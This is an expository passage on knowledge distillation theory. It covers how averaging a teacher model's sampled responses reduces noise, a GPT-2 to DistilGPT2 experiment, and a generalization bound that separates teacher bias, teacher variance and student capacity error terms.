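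Self-distillation is the special case in which teacher and student have the same features. When the teacher is stronger, the student benefits in a different way, by inheriting the teacher's lower error in the directions it learns. In one simulation, a student trained on 500,000 teacher-labelled examples was nearly as accurate as its teacher, which had seen only 2,000 real labels. Training the student directly on those 2,000 labels gave lower accuracy.

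### Averaging the teacher's responses

A teacher that gives random answers, such as a language model that samples its text, adds noise of its own to its underlying prediction. In the linear regression that Cui and Pei analyse, averaging k responses to each input divides the variance this noise causes by k. If the noise in one response has variance σ_T², the student's expected squared error on new labels is

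(teacher's underlying error) + cσ_T²/k + (noise in the test labels),

where c depends on the inputs and is roughly the number of weights divided by the number of training inputs. If the three terms are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.25 for a single response, the total is 0.38. Nine responses bring it down to 0.30, and no number of responses can bring it below 0.29.

Whether this student beats its teacher depends on whether we compare it with a single response from the teacher or with the teacher's underlying prediction. If c = 0.1, then σ_T² = 0.9, and a single response has an error of 0.94 against the noise-free truth. The student's error is only 0.13, because it has averaged over many inputs. The teacher's underlying prediction has an error of 0.04, which the student can approach but not beat. Collecting one response to each of k times as many inputs would reduce the noise about as much as collecting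 k responses to each original input.

The underlying error of 0.04 is that of one trained teacher, so it includes both the bias of the teacher's training method and the chance effects of its training set. Querying the same teacher again changes neither. Averaging separately trained teachers, as Xu and colleagues do, reduces the chance effects but not the bias.

Averaging responses also does not reduce the student's own randomness, which may matter more in language models. Cui and Pei distilled GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions and measured how closely the students' answers resembled the correct ones. The average similarity was 0.319 with one response per question, 0.352 when three responses were averaged and 0.365 with five. The variance between students did not fall. It was 0.015, 0.016 and 0.017 respectively. Cui and Pei describe the improved students as substantially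 more stable, but these variances don't support that.

### A separate cost for limited capacity

A student that is too small to reproduce its teacher makes errors that better teaching cannot remove. Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, give this a term of its own. They bound the student's generalization gap, which is its expected loss on new data minus its average loss on the teacher-labelled training data:

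student's gap ≤ teacher's gap + σ√(2K).

Here σ limits how much the teacher's gap fluctuates, and K is the KL divergence between the student's whole training process and the teacher's, including their datasets. Because K is never negative, the right-hand side is never below the teacher's gap. The bound can therefore limit how much larger the student's gap is than the teacher's, but it can't show that the student's gap is smaller. A small gap also doesn't mean a small error, since a model that is equally bad on training data and new data has no gap.

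In a linear model with Gaussian noise, Li and He bound K by a sum that includes separate terms for three sources of error:

- **Teacher bias** is the squared error of the teacher's average weights on the training inputs.
- **Teacher variance** is the spread of the teacher's predictions around that average. The teacher draws its weights at random after seeing the data, so this is variation given one training set, and does not include the variation between training sets.
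- **Student capacity** is what the student discards because its weight matrix has limited rank, meaning that it can use only a few independent combinations of the inputs.

Other terms measure how differently the two models' weights vary and penalize the teacher's spread a second time. To illustrate the capacity term, suppose the teacher's predictions on the training inputs have three independent components with squared sizes of 9, 4 and 1, for a total of 14. A student of rank 2 discards the smallest component, losing 1 of the 14 units, and a student of rank 1 discards the two smallest, losing 5.

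The terms also respond differently to more data. As the number of training examples n grows, the teacher's bias and variance terms stay roughly constant, because errors accumulate over more examples but the teacher's weights become more precise. The capacity term grows in proportion to n. For a stable training algorithm, σ shrinks as 1/√n, so the teacher's share of the bound shrinks toward zero, while the error from the student's limited rank remains.
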